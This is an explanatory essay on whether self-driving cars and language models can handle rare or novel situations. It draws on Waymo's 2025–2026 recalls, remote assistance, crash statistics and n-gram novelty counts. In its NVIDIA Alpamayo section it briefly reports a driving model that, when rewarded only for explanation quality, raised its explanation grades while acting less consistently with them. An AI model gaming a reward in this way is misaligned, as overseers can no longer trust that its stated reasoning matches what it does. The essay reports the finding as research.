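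Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that none of the incidents involved a collision and that he was confident the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He may be right, since Austin records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, but a fair comparison requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and other drivers each came across a stopped bus. Some of the violations were serious. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

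In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether a recall had adequately fixed their failure to stop for school buses. According to its notice, *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car already had the new software. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Talk1370 reported that a car passed a loading bus in Austin on 25 March. The summer holidays partly explain the lack of citations since then, but the period also includes the start of a new school year, so later changes may have worked where the first one failed.

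### Flooded roads

Detecting water on a road is easier than judging its depth. An inch of water and a foot of water can look the same from the driver's seat because the surface hides the road. The right response also changes abruptly with depth, from slowing down for a shallow puddle to not entering a deep flood at any speed.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit reached a flooded section that was too deep to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, which would have been appropriate for a puddle. The software may have applied its response for ordinary wet roads, but the report doesn't give a cause. Koopman counts flooded roads among his outliers.

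As a first remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day so that its cars would avoid faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 cars. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when the regulator, NHTSA, acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

Shrinking the operating domain in this way keeps cars away from a rare event without making them able to handle it. It works well when the company can predict the event. Heavy rain usually appears in a forecast, and water collects on the same low stretches of road, but a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day. The company also loses rides with each restriction.

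### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks change the road faster than mapmakers can update their maps. A lane that was open in the afternoon may be closed by night, with its painted lines still in place and only a row of cones to show the closure. A car can fit through the gaps between the cones, and the closed lane may look clearer than the open one.

Waymo's cars repeatedly had trouble with freeway roadworks during 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring incidents, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) summarises the recall documents for the autumn ones.

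| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo or the state did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to make the cars more aware of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and had new software in all of them by 29 June |
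| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involved closed lanes | |
| 9 November | Three more incidents involved closed lanes | California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November; Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 cars |

Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June software was supposed to improve recognition and give construction zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also tried to identify planned roadworks in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had driven into roadworks.

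Freeway service resumed on 25 June. There were 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after corrective action for similar ones in May. The new recall covered the whole fleet, including the sixth-generation cars that the June recall had left out. At the end of November, Waymo still had no software remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

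Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). A car in the wrong lane can still detect a worker or a parked truck and brake. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan criticises the cars' behaviour but thinks they avoid obstacles well enough that the outcome would probably not have been too bad.

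Still, 11 incidents are too few to show that the risk is small. Even if one intrusion in five ended in a crash, the chance of seeing no crashes in 11 intrusions would be 9%. By the usual 5% standard, the autumn record rules out only crash rates above about 24% per intrusion. Road crews are often on foot, so even one crash could do a great deal of harm.

### Police officers who direct traffic

Police officers can suspend the ordinary rules of the road in ways that appear on no map or sign. In a traffic break, a familiar manoeuvre on California freeways, patrol cars with flashing lights zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, so that crews ahead have time to remove debris or clear a crash. The movement resembles a drunk driver's weaving, and a cautious driver might reasonably want to get past a drunk. Drivers can tell the two apart by the flashing lights and by knowing why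 police drive like that.

On 10 November 2026, the day after the three incidents, a Waymo car tried to overtake a traffic break and, according to Rivers, drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The incident contributed to California's freeway ban. Hogan recalls that he hadn't heard of traffic breaks before he moved to the state, and that his first one confused him. He still slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, because it seemed obvious that the officer didn't want to be passed.

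Waymo filed a separate recall that month over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand at intersections. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Software has to retain an instruction to stop when a van passes in front of the officer, as a human driver would. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

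Hogan adds that the person waving cars through a red light may not be a police officer, and that an officer's detour may lead onto a freeway where the car is not allowed to drive. He thinks there are a million more such questions and expects Waymo to settle them as they come, "recall by recall". That would be slow in Koopman's long-list scenario, where a thousand repairs make almost no difference. But Hogan handled his first traffic break by generalising from what he already knew about police. If the software could do the same, Waymo would not have to encounter every variation first.

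### Whether these events were rare

Researchers who build driving datasets often measure rarity as a share of recorded driving. Xu and colleagues found about one difficult mile in every 3,000 in Waymo's logs. At that rate, the company's 271 million driverless miles would include about 90,000 difficult miles. An event that is rare per mile can therefore still appear thousands of times in a large fleet's logs.

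Events familiar to every driver can also look rare when measured as a share of miles. Few miles include a school bus with its stop arm out, but in Austin hundreds of buses go out every school day. Roadworks are just as ordinary. Whether either was an edge case in Koopman's sense depends on how well Waymo's training data covered it, and outsiders can't inspect that data.

The recall reports give a reason to doubt that missing examples caused the first school-bus failures. The software already had the rule against blocking priority vehicles, but the cars began to leave stopped buses too early only after the August 2025 release. If the earlier software could wait for a bus, a lack of buses in the data is an unlikely cause. The new predictions in that release had upset the balance between two sensible rules.

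Something similar happened on the freeways in May, when the software put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of a closed lane. In both cases it needed to learn from the context which of two familiar rules to follow. These failures mostly belong to the second part of the failure-rate formula, which covers mistakes in familiar kinds of situation, so a fleet could still make them even if its unseen share were close to zero.

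A defender of the edge-case argument can answer that the context was new even if the bus was not, because probably no car had met that particular bus on that road with that gap in the traffic. Every scene is new in this sense, so counting each new context as a new kind of event would make the argument's second premise true by definition.

It is better to group failures by whether one fix would end them all. The correction of November 2025 dealt with a conflict between two rules, but it could not help when a remote agent gave the wrong answer in January. On the freeways, the Phoenix cars had missed signs at closed ramps, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones that closed a neighbouring lane. School buses and roadworks may therefore be dozens of separate problems for engineers, even though a newspaper reader sees only two.

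The variety of these cases supports the first premise of the edge-case argument, that new kinds of situation keep turning up. The cases are weaker evidence for the second premise, that learned systems fail because their training data lacked the situation. The flooded road and the traffic break fit the second premise best. The school bus failures fit it less well, because the first known cause was a software change and another was human error.

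### When one cause stops many cars

Koopman's calculation assumes that surprises are independent, so trouble for one car doesn't make trouble for another more likely. But on 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and gave cars across the city the same problem.

Waymo's software already had a rule to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. In some cases a car would also ask remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Cars detected the first dark lights at about noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours, according to a document filed with the CPUC, California's utilities commission. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number.

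According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that they formed a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

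*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Fewer cars may have been involved, because one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the streets, and the company complied.

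A single dark traffic light is a minor problem with a known solution. The rare event was that so many went dark at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road and each needs help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. About ten will need help at any moment, and almost never more than 25, so 25 remote agents can nearly always respond immediately. If a power cut then leaves 200 of the cars needing help at dark intersections at the same time, most of them will have to wait, even if each question is easy to answer.

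The queue can grow quickly. In a hypothetical case where the agents can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, the next car has 200 requests ahead of it and waits five minutes for an answer. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

Because the cars' requests had a common cause, one remedy could also address them all. Waymo can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to send a request. This should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure could cause every car to send some other request at once, or cut the cars off from the people who respond.

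Shared software can cause many cars to fail together, even without a disaster. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but on 18 May seven cars with the same software entered the closed lanes.

Clusters like this also distort estimates of the unseen share. Waymo's spring recall report lists 13 intrusions into freeway roadworks, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Suppose each date represents one kind of situation. If each car counts as one observation, only one of the three kinds appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next intrusion will be of a new kind is 1/13, or 8%. If each date counts as one observation, all three kinds appear exactly once and the estimate is 100%. The sample is far too small to make either figure reliable, but counting by car tends to make the tail look shorter than it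 is. Similarly, the 1,600 stoppages in San Francisco amount to little more than one observation of how a driverless fleet copes with a citywide power cut.

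## How driverless cars are made to cope with rare events, and their safety record

After a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo could prepare its whole fleet for another. To prepare for events their fleets have rarely or never met, companies collect more driving data, search for rare scenes or simulate them, and start from models that already encode some knowledge of the world. They also let cars request help from people, and keep cars out of conditions they handle badly. Most companies combine several of these methods, so a good safety record is hard to credit to any one of them.

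### Collecting more miles

Tesla has far more driving data than its competitors because its customers collect it while using a level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In January 2026, after Tesla had missed another deadline for removing the supervision, Musk said that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of data. He had earlier said 6 billion, and Tesla already had about 7 billion, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026).

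Tesla's cars passed 10 billion miles a few months later, and by then they were adding about 29 million miles a day (Electrek, *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles*, 2026). Unsupervised driving followed, but on a very small scale. Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by July (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026) and nearly 2 million by October. Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for the second quarter of 2027. Even then, it will work only for owners who add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, and only inside that fleet's zones (Lambert, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, 2026).

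Waymo has driven 271 million driverless miles, less than 3% of Tesla's supervised total, though it also drives billions of miles in simulation. The number of miles driven on the road therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two companies.

The formula for the unseen share gives no reason to expect a breakthrough at 10 billion miles either. Going from 6 billion miles to 10 billion cuts the unseen share by about 23% if the Zipf exponent is 2, and by about 10% if it is 1.25. The improvement is gradual in both cases, and no particular total marks the point at which a car becomes safe to drive without supervision.

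The chip maker NVIDIA found a similar slowdown in an experiment for *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Its researchers trained a small driving model on different numbers of video segments. The model proposed six paths for the next six seconds, and the error was the average distance between the best of these and the path the recorded car took. With 100,000 segments the error was 1.016 metres at best. With 500,000 it was 0.880 metres, and with 2 million it was 0.874. The first increase cut the error by 13% and the next by less than 1%. The researchers gave every model the same number of training steps, so longer training might have reduced the error further with the largest set.

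Another weakness of supervised miles is that when a driver takes over, the recording shows what the person did but not whether the car would have got out of trouble by itself. Electrek adds that good human drivers haven't met every situation either, but their general competence lets them deal with most new ones. A company can't tell from a count of miles when its software is that competent.

### Finding rare scenes and generating new ones

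A company can also look for the scenes its software handles badly and train on more of them. Mobileye's search agent, Meteor, searches a library of millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, has described each clip in about 120 words and scored it for things such as visibility and rarity.

When the driving software fails on a training example, Meteor generates a possible cause and looks for similar scenes. After the software failed on people whose legs or heads were hidden, Meteor searched the library using phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", and ran the software on the results. If the errors on such a set are well above average, Meteor keeps its explanation and passes the pictures on for training. If the library has too few examples, a generative model produces more.

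This changes what the training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a very rare scene adds almost nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead want to minimise the loss on the worst scenario:

min over θ of [ max over s of the average loss on variations of s ]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and s for a scenario, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic. They average over many variations of the scenario because searching for the single worst picture would often turn up a mislabeled one.

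Meteor's search begins with a failure in data that Mobileye already has, so a kind of event missing from that data gives it nothing to investigate. Meteor also counts an error as real only if it can name the scenario, so it may dismiss an error with an obscure cause as bad luck. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give examples of what Meteor finds but no figures for how much the driving improves.

Developers can simulate events that no fleet has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, whereas most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. An engineer can type a request for a tornado or an elephant, rearrange the road and traffic, or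 replay a real drive with the car behaving differently. The simulator can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

The general video model provides knowledge that driving data lacks, such as what an elephant looks like and how it moves. But someone still has to think of the event or find a video of it, and the simulated elephant may not behave like a real one. Koopman expects generated data to help with some new combinations of familiar things, but doubts it will be enough, because a generative model is also limited by the statistics of its training data.

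Being able to simulate a rare scene also doesn't guarantee that a car will respond to it correctly. Waymo's simulated examples in February included a flooded street with furniture floating in it. In April one of its cars drove into a flooded road. Waymo has not said whether it had trained its driving software on such scenes by then, and the simulated flood was much more obvious than water of uncertain depth.

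### Starting from models trained on text and images

A network trained only on driving data has to learn from that data what a fire or an elephant is. One that was first trained on large amounts of text and images may already know this, and only has to connect that knowledge with steering and braking. This would weaken the second premise of the edge-case argument, because the car could handle events missing from its driving data.

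NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the best-documented attempt to help driverless cars cope with rare events. Each combines a vision-language model with a part that plans the car's path. NVIDIA trained the first version on 80,000 hours of driving, including 700,000 video segments with written explanations that link what the car sees to what it should do. On the road, the model writes a short explanation, for instance that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers, and then produces a path.

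The explanations helped most in hard scenes. They reduced the error of the planned path by about 5% in ordinary driving, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres, and by about 12% on a set of challenging scenes, from 0.994 to 0.868 metres.

The researchers also had the model drive through 75 difficult 20-second scenes in a simulator. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, with margins of two or three points on each figure. The share with a close encounter fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene. The average distance between incidents hardly changed, going from 0.86 to 0.87 km, if we count only the times the car left the road and the close encounters that were its own fault.

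The model without explanations had the same initial training and driving clips, so the comparison measures what written reasoning adds to whatever general knowledge the model started with. It doesn't isolate the value of knowledge learned from the web.

NVIDIA (2026) tested how well models reason about driving scenes outside the training distribution. Its largest driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, had trained on about 115,000 hours of driving video and scored 0.433. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.502. Broad knowledge therefore seems to help models at least understand unusual events on the road.

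Driving is harder to improve in this way. NVIDIA says Alpamayo 2 Super's larger size helps it generalise from sparse examples. The model has more than three times as many parameters as the previous version, but its path error on challenging scenes fell only from 0.916 to 0.911 metres. In the simulator, the average distance between incidents rose from 1.37 km (±0.10) to 1.50 km (±0.13).

A model can also explain a scene well and then drive badly. *Alpamayo-R1* describes rewarding an early version of its model only for good explanations. The model's average grade for explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but its score for acting consistently with them fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and its paths got slightly worse. Adding a reward for consistency raised the consistency score to 0.85 and improved the paths.

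The published Alpamayo models run in data centres, where they can label driving clips and train smaller models that fit in a car. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with these smaller models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. A large model's information about elephants will help on the road only if this training passes it on to the smaller model.

### Asking a person

Koopman believes that driverless taxis could not yet operate without remote assistance, except under very tight restrictions. Remote assistants are there to provide common sense, which he thinks machine learning lacks.

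He sets four conditions for remote help to be safe. The car has to detect when it needs help, which is hard because learned systems tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar cases. The person who answers has to understand the scene, including what happened just before the request, since a pedestrian on the ground may have tripped or been hit. That person also needs enough time, perhaps tens of seconds, and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Remote staff must also make very few dangerous mistakes, because the car often cannot check their answers.

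Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 situations that its software can't handle. If the cars request help in 900 of them and the staff answer 99% correctly, the staff will give nine wrong answers. In the other 100 situations, the cars carry on without requesting help. Better staff training could prevent at most nine failures, so most of the remaining risk comes from cars not detecting that they need help.

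In the school-bus incident of 12 January 2026, however, the car did request help, and the agent made the mistake. The car abandoned a correct decision because it gave the agent's answer more weight than its own software's.

Waymo refused to tell San Francisco officials its ratio of remote staff to cars in March 2026, but it had published both numbers the month before. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. The cars drive more than four million miles a week. Even if all 70 staff were busy every minute, they could give each mile only about ten seconds of attention, and a mile takes three minutes at 20 mph. The software must therefore do nearly all of the driving without help.

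The staff work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), they advise the cars but do not steer them, and only a US team that responds to crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car. This limits the damage a bad connection or a careless agent can do. It also means that many agents can't move a stalled car, which is a problem under Koopman's third condition.

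American companies follow no common standard for helping driverless cars remotely. Senator Ed Markey questioned seven of them in February 2026 and found large differences in staff qualifications and response times. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven disclosed how often its cars need help.

### Shrinking the operating domain

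The simplest way to deal with a rare event is to keep the cars away from it. Waymo did this after its trouble with floods and freeway roadworks, and Tesla has done it from the start. Lambert reports that Tesla's robotaxis serve six metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones, and that they keep to low-speed routes, largely avoid highways and stay out of areas that are harder to drive in.

A restriction works immediately and needs no training data. A restriction to lower speeds also makes the remaining failures less dangerous, because the car has more time to stop and any collision is milder. But, as with the floods, restrictions work only for hazards that the company can predict.

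Restrictions also make it harder to know how the cars would perform elsewhere. A million safe miles on slow streets are weak evidence that the cars would be safe on motorways, and the share of situations they have not met before can rise sharply when they move to a new city or type of road.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo regularly updates the crash statistics on its safety page, which compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas. The current figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. The totals below are calculated from the published rates and differences.

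| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's total | Expected total for human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 180 | about 1,020 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 440 |

Chance can't explain differences this large. With a count of three, the true average could plausibly be as high as nine, which is still far below 58.

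To calculate the benchmark, researchers divided the number of cars in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same counties. They included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, they gave the most weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The counts for both Waymo and human drivers include crashes that were another driver's fault.

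The data come from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. But federal rules require it to report its crashes, and anyone can download the list and repeat the calculation. Waymo raised the human benchmark for all injuries from about 2.6 to 3.77 because human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be almost three-quarters lower than the benchmark. Waymo did not correct the benchmark for serious injuries in this way.

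Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk or tired people and those in old cars without modern safety features. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent car models. Comparing Waymo with only sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

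Waymo's advantage varies widely with the type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 169, and these make up nearly half of all their injury crashes. A car can do little about some of them. In June 2026, a speeding SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver was seriously injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

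The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them, so it doesn't cover the roads where Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes in 2026. It also omits crashes in which a Waymo touched nothing, even if the car helped to cause them, because police data on human drivers omit these too. A stalled Waymo that delays an ambulance may do serious harm without appearing in the figures. Neither dataset includes much driving in snow.

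The figures also cover the whole service, including remote assistance and the limits on where the cars may go. They show that the service is much safer than the average driver on the same streets, but not how well the software would drive without help or restrictions.

Tesla's unsupervised record is too short for a comparison like this. The company reported "zero notable incidents" in its first 380,000 miles. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would average between one and two injury crashes over that distance, with about a one-in-four chance of having none.

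### What the record shows about deaths

The estimate that a fleet needs about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than people assumes a round human rate of one death per 100 million miles. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the actual American rate of 1.09. The chance of having no deaths then falls to 5%, or 1/20, at

n = ln 20 / 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

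By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars were less than a week's driving short of that distance. But the calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but RAND's death rate for human drivers includes deaths no matter who caused the crash, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

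One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and three raise it to about 710 million. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, so at most three of them were fatal, though the company leaves out crashes for which it has no police report. At RAND's rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths on average. Waymo's record on deaths alone is therefore consistent with its cars being either much safer than human drivers or no safer.

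Comparing a driverless fleet with RAND's rate is somewhat unfair to the fleet. If two human drivers collide and one dies, that death is spread over the miles of both cars. If a Waymo collides with a human driver, the crash counts fully against Waymo, but the other car's miles are left out. National figures also include rural roads and freeways, where risks differ from those on city streets.

Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers, but it points to indirect evidence, including a study that simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The large reduction in serious injuries also makes fewer deaths likely, since both often come from the same kinds of crash.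 The injury data would be less reassuring if the software had a rare failure that was usually fatal, because such a failure might not have appeared in the data yet.

The count can also change quickly. On 16 November 2026, a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into another Waymo. One person went to hospital with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

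### Few serious crashes and many new failures

Waymo's five recalls in a year show that new kinds of failure keep turning up, but its crash rates show that these failures have seldom hurt anyone.

New failures also become more visible as a fleet grows. If a fleet meets a new kind of trouble once every million miles, this happens about twice a year at 40,000 miles a week and about four times a week at four million. The number of videos of embarrassing failures can therefore rise while the risk per mile stays the same or falls.

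Koopman counts a dangerous mistake as a safety problem even if nobody is hurt, because "getting lucky doesn't scale". He thinks companies don't need to handle every edge case, only enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. He expects that to take at least a decade, if training can achieve it at all, and he regards the industry's dependence on remote assistants as an admission of defeat.

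Waymo replies that remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and has helped it expand safely. It also argues that a large fleet regularly meets situations that would challenge an individual driver, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. If its cars could not handle many of these, their crash rates would not be so low. This is a good answer for dangers that are rare for one person but common for a fleet. Low crash rates are weaker evidence that the cars can handle a traffic break or a flooded road, which a fleet may meet only a few times before it has to respond correctly.

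Mobileye and NVIDIA argue that better methods can handle rare events that more data alone can't, either by finding what rare failures have in common or by reasoning about unfamiliar scenes. If they are right, cars should need less help per mile, even as they spread to new cities. The companies could test this with their records of how often assistance is requested, but they have not published those records.

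## How much of text and code is rare or new

Anyone can download a large collection of text or code and count what is in it, whereas outsiders can't inspect Waymo's driving logs. Researchers have done such counts for decades, at first to build speech recognisers and more recently to find out how much language models copy from their training data. They have found that almost every sequence of more than a few words that people write is new, so the first premise of the edge-case argument holds for language too.

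### Words and word sequences

Because the Zipf exponent for English words is close to 1, the word at rank r is about r times rarer than the most common word. *using google as language model* (2006) estimates that "the" makes up about 5% of running text and that a typical noun appears once in 10,000 to 50,000 words. Such a noun would rank between about 500th and 2,500th, and tens of thousands of words would be rarer.

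The law also implies that about half of the different words in a text occur only once. In a million words, "the" would occur about 50,000 times and the word at rank r about 50,000/r times. That number is between 1 and 2 for ranks 25,000 to 50,000, so half of the vocabulary would occur once, and real texts tend to have about the same proportion. But these 25,000 words would make up only 2.5% of the text. By the Good-Turing method, the chance that the next word will be new is also 2.5%.

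New combinations are much more common than new words. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10 billion pairs and 10^15 triples. Most of these are nonsense, but no collection of text contains all the sensible ones. *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) describes a count of every three-word sequence in 38 million words of newspaper articles. A third of the three-word sequences in new articles from the same source were missing from that count, and the great majority of those counted had occurred only once.

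A speech recogniser of that period could handle a new triple because it fell back on the frequencies of pairs and single words. Changing the source of the text caused more trouble. When researchers trained a model on Dow Jones newswire and tested it on Associated Press stories from the same months, its perplexity doubled. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. For modelling casual phone conversations, 2 million words of transcripts of such calls were much more useful than 140 million words of television and radio news.

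Text collections have since become thousands of times larger. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, a public collection of 334 billion tokens from web pages, books, code and emails. They looked up every sequence in the first 1,000 tokens of each of 500 documents, which came from Reddit and scientific papers and were written after the Pile's cut-off date. Only 5% of the two-token sequences were absent from the Pile, compared with 98% of the ten-token sequences. On average, the longest sequence ending at a given token that also appeared in the Pile was 4.74 tokens long.

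So even when the collection grew from 38 million words to 334 billion tokens, a typical match was still only about five tokens long. Each extra token multiplies the number of plausible sequences, so covering slightly longer ones takes a collection many times larger. Merrill and colleagues calculate that almost every sequence of 23 or more tokens in fresh text should be new. Based on how well the best models predicted the Pile, they assume that nine tokens in ten carry at least 1.8 bits of information. At that rate, the number of plausible sequences slightly more than triples with every token, and after 24 tokens it exceeds the number of tokens in the Pile. Ten times as much text would raise the limit by only about two tokens.

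Some text repeats at much greater length because people copy it. Merrill and colleagues also checked documents that the Pile's makers had set aside for testing. A quarter of these shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the rest of the Pile, and 2.4% matched it for all of their first 1,000 tokens. A test set drawn from the same collection as the training data can therefore make text look much less novel than it is.

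The same search shows how much a language model copies. In text from Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion adjustable numbers that researchers trained on the Pile, 93% of the ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% in the human documents. When the researchers set the model to choose likelier tokens more often, the share dropped to 71%. Many of the copied sequences were pieces of software licences and boilerplate code. One of these, 64 tokens long, occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Since most of its sequences were new, the model was doing more than retrieving stored text, though a new sequence can be wrong.

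### Source code

Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, estimated how much of a new project a programmer could finish by only copying and pasting existing code. They compared 6,000 open-source projects with a collection of 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java. They ignored matches between identical files or files with the same name, so that copied files would not inflate the results.

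With pieces of six tokens, or about one line, the programmer could assemble 63% of the median C project. The share fell to 8% with pieces of 20 tokens, about three lines, and to 2% with pieces of 77 tokens. At the shorter lengths, Java projects were slightly more repetitive than C projects, and C++ projects were less repetitive.

These figures would be higher today, because a larger collection would contain more of the pieces. At nearly seven tokens a line, the whole collection had about 3 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the Pile's total. The figures also aren't directly comparable with those for English, because Gabel and Su count a token as familiar if any matching piece covers it, whereas Merrill and colleagues count the sequences themselves.

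Small pieces of code repeat because programmers have little freedom at that scale. A programming language's grammar determines where brackets, semicolons and keywords go, and anyone who uses a popular library has to call its functions as its makers specified. Habit reduces variety further, since most programmers write a simple loop over a list in the same few ways. Gabel and Su thought it entirely possible that every useful statement in C had already been written.

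A whole project is more likely to be new than a single line, partly because lines can be combined in so many ways. A programmer who used only 1,000 familiar lines could still write 10^30 different ten-line sequences. People also have little reason to rewrite a program that already exists, because software costs almost nothing to copy. They usually install the existing program and write new code only when it doesn't do what they want, so the new project must differ from the old ones in at least some respect.

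Entire files do repeat, though, for the same reason that long passages of text do. *DéjàVu* (2017), a study by Crista Lopes and colleagues, covered 4.5 million projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, excluding forks (copies of whole projects). They contained 482 million files but only 85 million different ones, so at least 82% of the files had a duplicate. Programmers often store copies of other people's libraries in their own projects, so the same file can appear in many projects without anyone solving the same problem twice.

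The number of different files also keeps growing. In *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019) examined the Software Heritage archive, which then held 4 billion different source files from 50 million projects. They found that the rate at which programmers produced files that didn't duplicate earlier ones had grown exponentially for more than 40 years.

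### What people ask chatbots for

A request of a dozen words is almost certainly a new sequence of words, but thousands of people may have asked for the same thing before. Companies that run chatbots sort requests by topic or task to see how varied the requests are.

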